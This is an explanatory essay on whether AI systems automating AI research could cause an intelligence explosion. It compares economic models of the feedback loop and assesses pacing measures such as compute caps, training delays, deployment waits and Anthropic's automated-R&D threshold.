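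Suppose the direct effect is 0.2 and ε_CA is 6.5. If ε_DC is 0.1, the total is 0.2 + 6.5 × 0.1 = 0.85. Software that is 1% more efficient then leads to only 0.85% more improvement each year, so percentage growth slows down. If ε_DC is 0.15, the total is about 1.18 and percentage growth speeds up. Because ε_CA and ε_DC are multiplied, the loop is weak if either is very small.

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

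return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

They set r, the return to research, at 1. They base the last factor on Epoch AI's capability index. A tenfold increase in training compute has typically raised a model's score by about 15 points, so one point corresponds to about 17% more compute. They assume that better software has the same effect as more compute, and they define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the last factor 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

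Raising the index by one point therefore takes software about 17% more efficient. If r is 1, research then needs about 17% more effort to keep the same pace, and the better model has to supply that extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

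### Where the 9% comes from

No study has measured how much research productivity rises with each index point. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The two models are 16 points apart. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they assume no uplift, because studies from early 2025 did not clearly show any speed-up from AI. For Opus 4.8, they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

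Steps of 15% would multiply to about 9, and the unrounded threshold would require an uplift of about 12. By this estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength needed to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, so the gain per point would be lower if Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8. METR, where two of the nine economists work, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

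Later reports of uplift are much higher. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about 10, and staff informally reported about 12. The newer models presumably also score higher on the index, so the gain is spread over more points.

| Uplift since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain per point over 16 points | Over 20 points | Over 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
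| 10 | 15.5% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| 12 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 10.9% |

Even an uplift of 12 works out to less than 15% per point if the models gained 20 points. But these figures are averages over the whole period, and the condition depends on the gain from the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain has been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift tripled from 4 to 12 between March and autumn 2026, the recent gain per point was above the threshold unless the index rose by more than seven or eight points in that time. However, both uplift figures are self-reports, and a modest error in either would change the answer.

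Labour uplift also overstates the gain in total research effort, which includes experiments. If labour and experiments count equally and experimental compute is fixed, a twelvefold labour uplift raises research effort only about 3.5-fold. Over 16 points, that is a gain of 8% per point.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If r is 2.1, in line with Ho's best guess for software progress, the threshold would be about 7%, and 9% would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. If r is 0.5, which allows for gains that depended on growing training runs, the threshold would be about 31%.

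Cunningham and colleagues also propose using spending to estimate the response of research effort. They multiply the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by the value of a better model relative to more copies. Older estimates put that relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a developer would need to spend more than half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 the whole budget would barely be enough.

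They found no data on this share. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so given OpenAI's report of a 100-fold increase in six months, internal coding models must have used no more than 1% of its research compute at the beginning of 2026. The share may have become substantial by July, but for most of the period that the 9% figure covers, it was far too small.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. A model of research that combines the two into one number implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and considers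 it equally implausible that many copies of a weak AI system could replace him.

An explosion requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but total progress depends more and more on the tasks that still need people. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, a developer with fixed chips has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The two conditions are

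r_E = g_E / g_R > 1 and r_C = g_C / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1.

- g_E is the growth rate of efficiency.
- g_R is the growth rate of research input, which Tadepalli measures by the number of staff.
- g_C is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks.

In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r_E = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

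Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then uses the human completion times in METR's test suite to estimate how much research work consists of tasks of each length, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before. With σ at 0.61, this gives r_C = 3.45.

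| | Estimate | 95% interval | Simulations that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability, r_C | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing inputs from ranges that span the published evidence, and 49% produced an intelligence explosion. He warns that this is not a probability, because the result depends on how he chose the ranges. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

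### How solid are the two estimates?

The efficiency estimate is a weighted average of four sources that disagree widely. The source with half the weight, inference costs at a fixed score on science questions, gives an r_E of about 1.36. The part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale gives only about 0.1. The other two sources, on language models and computer vision, give values slightly above 1.

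The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks, those with measured human times of more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while public models have already reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. The estimate therefore relies on extrapolation for longer tasks, where the remaining human work lies. Including tasks of one to four hours in the fit would reduce r_C to about 1.4.

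In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's horizon is a poor guide to real research. He compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's horizon extrapolated from Epoch AI's index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Tadepalli's result depends only on how fast the horizon grows, so a constant gap would not affect it. But Naam also finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, r_C would fall below 1 if the horizon on real research took longer than about 15 months to double.

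Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while people keep the hard-to-specify work between tasks. That could conflict with Tadepalli's formula, which assumes that the human share of research keeps shrinking at a steady percentage rate. If that share stopped shrinking at a tenth, output could never exceed about 370 times what the same people would produce without AI, however much inference compute was available. If it stopped at half, the limit would be about six times. Research could therefore accelerate a great deal or very little before people became the bottleneck, depending on where their share stopped shrinking.

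The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is compute for training and experiments. The model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so it assumes that a shortage of training or experimental compute never slows progress. The data come from years in which both kinds of compute were growing quickly. If research input includes experimental compute, its growth rate rises from 0.86 to about 1.15 and r_E falls to 0.8. That change alone moves the central estimate from just above the threshold to clearly below it.

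Tadepalli's model also leaves out one route to faster progress, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient. When both conditions hold, the model predicts infinite progress in finite time, but Ord's argument about the minimum time for each trip around the loop casts doubt on that prediction. The conditions are therefore more useful as a test of whether progress keeps accelerating.

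### The case for diminishing returns

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to its own development without causing an explosion. He thinks an explosion requires a loop that can run without people, produces larger improvements each time and does not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three requirements, making progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

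Lambert's main example of friction is that agents work best on one measure at a time. They can lower a model's test loss or raise its reward in an RL environment, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he says, more than 90% of the challenge lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful.

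This is a good reason to expect the benefit of AI research to fall once the easily measured gains run out, but Lambert doesn't estimate when that would happen. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though the company's growing stock of chips could have hidden them.

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks impressive gains in AI use hide sharply diminishing returns, since keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and admits that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

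Whether capability scores show diminishing returns depends on the scale used. On Epoch AI's index, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points for weak and strong models alike, so equal gains in score take exponentially more compute. This would be true whether each point made research 5% or 20% more productive. But under Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%, progress would fizzle out at 5% and accelerate at 20%.

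The same ambiguity affects Lambert's prediction of linear progress, because a steady rise on the index requires exponential growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the links of the loop together. If they doubled the number of index points for every gain, each point would help research half as much, and the loop's strength would stay the same.

Naam's figure also implies a much weaker loop than their own calibration, which puts the shortfall at less than twofold. With their threshold, a shortfall of 5–10 times would mean that each index point raises research effort by about 1.5–3%, or roughly 30–60% over 16 points. This looks very low next to the uplifts reported at Anthropic, but if labour is only half of research, a 30–60% gain in total effort would correspond to a labour uplift of about 1.6 to 2.7. The direct evidence for mid-2026 supports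 an uplift of at least 2, so Naam's range is low but not impossible.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation of why AI can improve on the best human work and still not replace the humans. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low ones quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones, while people can reach them all. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples left is

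λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples per unit of spending. These rates are unrelated to the returns to software research. Suppose the agent can reach half the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do.

| Units spent | Apples left if only agents work | Apples left if only people work |
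|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 90% |
| 3 | 52% | 74% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 14% |

After three units of spending, the agent is far ahead, with a remainder of 52% against the humans' 74%. Three more units reduce the agent's remainder only to 50%, but reduce the humans' to 55%. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that even if one agent run is worth a week of human work, two runs may not be worth two weeks. They loosely estimate that in March 2026 agents were worth between a week and a month of professional effort on optimisation problems.

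In several projects, AI has found real but modest improvements to model training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. Karpathy said they were real improvements he had missed, though not groundbreaking research. In the nanoGPT speedrun contest, two early AI contributions cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, an optimiser invented by human contestants, cut it by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

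Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that also tested how agents perform with larger budgets. The agents found some cheap ways to speed up nanoGPT training, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, and agents may find more easy gains in a frontier developer's newer software. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam is similarly sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

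In the apple-picking model, progress jumps with each new generation of AI, then returns to the human pace. Frequent model releases could make a series of these jumps look smooth. Cunningham and Shetty also expect agents to find more easy gains in prompts and scaffolds, which take few resources to test, than in pretraining.

The model still allows an explosion. Suppose one generation's discoveries double the next generation's time horizon, and the longer horizon brings enough new discoveries within reach to more than double the horizon after that. Each generation then improves its successor by more than the last one did, with no human help. In Cunningham and Shetty's terms, this requires the apples just above the agent's reach to be dense enough. A plateau for one model is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, because an explosion depends on how much further the next model gets.

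### Where the models disagree

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength over the past two years, while Tadepalli's conditions describe its long-run strength if current trends continue. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself today can therefore be consistent with an explosion in 49% of simulations. The loop would become strong enough as AI took over more research tasks and each better model added more to research effort.

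Both papers also estimate the return to software research at close to 1, but the estimates are not independent. Both divide similar rates of software progress by similar rates of growth in research input, and both rely partly on the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. An error in that study would bias both estimates in the same direction.

Tadepalli's simulations and the apple-picking model disagree more sharply about what limits AI researchers. In the simulations, efficiency is the tighter constraint 80% of the time, so a developer would gain most from more AI labour on the same chips. In the apple-picking model, AI labour is already plentiful, and adding more achieves little until a new model can find harder ideas. Developers could test this by giving the same agents ten times the inference budget on unsolved research problems. If progress barely changed, capability would be the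 bottleneck, and Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 would be too optimistic.

| Argument | Measurement that would test it | Result that would favour an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | Extra research output from a model one index point better, with staff and chips fixed | More than about 15% |
| Tadepalli's efficiency condition | Yearly fall in the inference compute needed for a fixed set of research tasks | More than about 2.4-fold |
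| Tadepalli's capability condition | Growth of the time horizon on a developer's real research | Doubling at least every 15 months or so |
| Apple-picking | Gains that each new model finds after the previous one has stopped improving the same code | Larger gains with each generation |

The thresholds in the first three rows assume that the other inputs stay at their central values. The first measurement would do the most to settle the dispute between Naam and Cunningham et al., because it directly addresses the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, which METR calls the most uncertain link. A developer could randomly assign research teams an older or a newer model, give every team the same chips, and compare how much each team improved a training recipe. A 15% difference between teams would be hard to detect, so two models several index points apart would give a clearer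 result.

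## What would the answers mean for compute limits and pauses?

A rule can slow AI progress only by reducing something that progress depends on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists the inputs as training compute, experimental compute, and human or automated labour. Safeguards that make a developer use these less efficiently would also slow progress. Disputes over what drives software progress are therefore also disputes over which rules would work. They gained practical importance on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. The next day, forecasters estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

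### Limits on training runs

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on any single training run would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, even counting their RL compute. A lower cap would block more models, but only temporarily. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the cap would have to fall tenfold a year to keep capabilities level.

Such a cap would work better if software gains depend on scale. Tillman calculates that freezing the size of training runs would stop the growth in compute and also slow software progress by nearly half.

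OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested that developers instead agree not to train models below a certain perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. This limit would cover gains from better algorithms and data as well as from extra chips, but not gains from post-training. A limit set at GPT-4o's pretraining loss would have allowed o1, which scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI, and would have blocked o3 only because o3's loss was 0.002 lower.

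*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that it is plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter ones despite the perplexity limit. Developers could also game the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z.

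They support the proposal anyway, as a standard that others could extend. Their larger worry is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held. Someone could leak or steal these unused algorithms, and a developer that broke the limit could catch up quickly.

### Limits on research compute

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation much. But the compute needed for innovations that took significant resources doubled each year, so a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time. The study covers only pretraining, and RL research may need more compute or less.

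Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a developer's compute. Their definition of capabilities research includes experiments, data generation, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with any of these. In their example, a developer uses 64% of its compute this way, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of about 4.3.

Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the cut reduced only experiments, progress would fall to 52% of its former pace. If AI did all the research, the cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers, and progress would fall to 23%. A cap on research compute could therefore matter even if testing ideas took little compute, provided that AI researchers did most of the work and used many chips. Tadepalli likewise concludes that the importance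 of research compute in Anthropic's acceleration is a reason for rules that restrict such compute.

A cap on the share of compute that goes to research weakens as total compute grows. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to You. At that rate, after little more than a year, 15% of the new total would be more compute than 64% of the original total. With a fixed stock of chips, the cut in research compute would last until the developer moved compute back to research.

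### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the training delay on 30 November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to manage the risks. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety incident prompted the decision.

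The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its simulation of AI progress. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models can still test training recipes, build RL environments and improve scaffolds, and the January run can use the results. The main loss is six weeks of the new model's help with research.

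A simple calculation shows how much depends on that help. If the new model speeds up research by a fraction u, going without it for 42 days costs

42 × u / (1 + u) days.

A speed-up of 5–8% gives a delay of two to three days. A speed-up of 50% gives 14 days, and a doubling gives 21. This calculation is much cruder than the group's simulation, and it leaves out the better recipe available to a later run.

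A short delay is therefore plausible only if software progress does not depend heavily on the newest base model. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 supports that assumption, since pretraining loss barely changed. But if the gains from Anthropic's existing base models were running out, or if researchers needed the new model for their experiments, much more of the six weeks could be lost. More time would also be lost if the next model were as large an advance as Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6.

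Anthropic's other measures may slow it further. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" relative to Anthropic's lead over its competitors, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland measures when dangerous capabilities arrive. If his estimate is right, the delay also harms Anthropic's long-term position less than the six-week figure suggests, although customers may still wait longer for the next model.

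### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, for models with significantly greater capabilities. Such a wait would apply to every cycle of the feedback loop, so it would impose a minimum generation time, which in Ord's argument rules out infinite growth in a finite time.

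Suppose that r is exactly 1, AI labour is the only input to research, and software would double every T days without a wait. With a wait of w days, the models doing the research are always w days behind the newest ones. The doubling time becomes T_w, where

T_w = T × 2^(w/T_w).

The last factor is the amount by which software improves during the wait.

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
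|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days |
| 60 days | 69 days | 94 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |
| 10 days | 17 days | 34 days |

A two-week wait has little effect at today's pace but would have a considerable effect in an intelligence explosion, the scenario that worries people most. By contrast, delaying one training run has only a one-time effect.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. They attribute the modest delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The table compares their results with the project's own estimates.

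| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
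| 15% cap on capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent of one another. The group also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei hopes pacing could gain an extra year or two, and in these estimates only the compute cap comes close to gaining that much.

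Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A rule covering only models with "significantly greater capabilities" might miss a series of small gains from RL or better scaffolds. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run.

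### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also reach it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires two things:

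- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed significantly. A sustained rate covers at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra compute or general productivity, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

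In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth. Efficiency would have to grow 27-fold if training compute still grew threefold, but only ninefold if training compute also grew ninefold. In the second case, chips would supply half of the extra progress.

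Experimental compute is harder to separate because its effect appears as software progress. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli's calculation gives 44%. The policy does not define what percentage counts as substantial, so even the lower figure might count.

In August, Anthropic's public position was that the speed-up was still below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

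Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently already met the threshold.

The data can't settle this dispute, because the interval around METR's main estimate of 1.9 extends well above and below 2. The policy's wording helps Cotra's case, since Anthropic need only "expect" a doubling and find AI's role "plausible". But the policy's baseline could help Anthropic's case, because it is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which may be higher than the average pace METR used.

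Crossing the threshold would call for safeguards such as much stronger security, complete logs of critical development work, systematic alignment tests and external review. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act early if a model is obviously dangerous. If he is right, the exact multiple may matter less than the company's judgement of the risk.

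### What developers could publish

Anthropic has proposed that developers report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Three kinds of figures would do most to show which limits would work:

- Efficiency growth, measured as the compute needed to reach a fixed score on an unchanged test. Separate figures for pretraining and post-training, at several sizes of training run, would show how much of the progress depends on scale.
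- The split of compute between pretraining, RL, experiments, AI researchers and customers, reported over time so that outsiders could test explanations such as Tadepalli's.
- The share of advances found by AI, weighted by how much each one improved the model. This would be more informative than the share of code, since AI can write most of the code for an idea that came from a person.

Each figure could mislead. For example, a general capability index may miss progress in research skills. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's internal Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, but scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. It is also hard to assign credit for an advance when a person suggests a direction and an agent finds the method.

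Compute figures would need outside checks, because a developer could label capabilities research as safety work or run it on someone else's chips. In the web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks on perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor would verify each report. Dean and Larsen think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if the developer had strong reasons to cheat.

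### The case against disclosure

Such figures could help competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment. Even a total can help a rival, because a sudden rise in efficiency shows that a better method exists, and a shift of compute towards RL suggests where to look for it. If competitors then moved faster, disclosure would undermine the slowdown it was meant to support.

This objection is strongest for training recipes and detailed experimental results, and weaker for broad totals. OpenAI, for example, has published its pretraining losses without revealing how it achieved them. Larsen and Dean add that competitors and the public need verified figures before they can trust a company that says it is slowing down.

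Developers could give the details to auditors and publish only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust conclusions they could not check, as they do with METR's 80% figure. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand METR's full report, which could let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Developers could also delay publication by several months. The figures would then be less useful to rivals, but in a fast intelligence explosion, regulators would be left with data on models the developer had already replaced.
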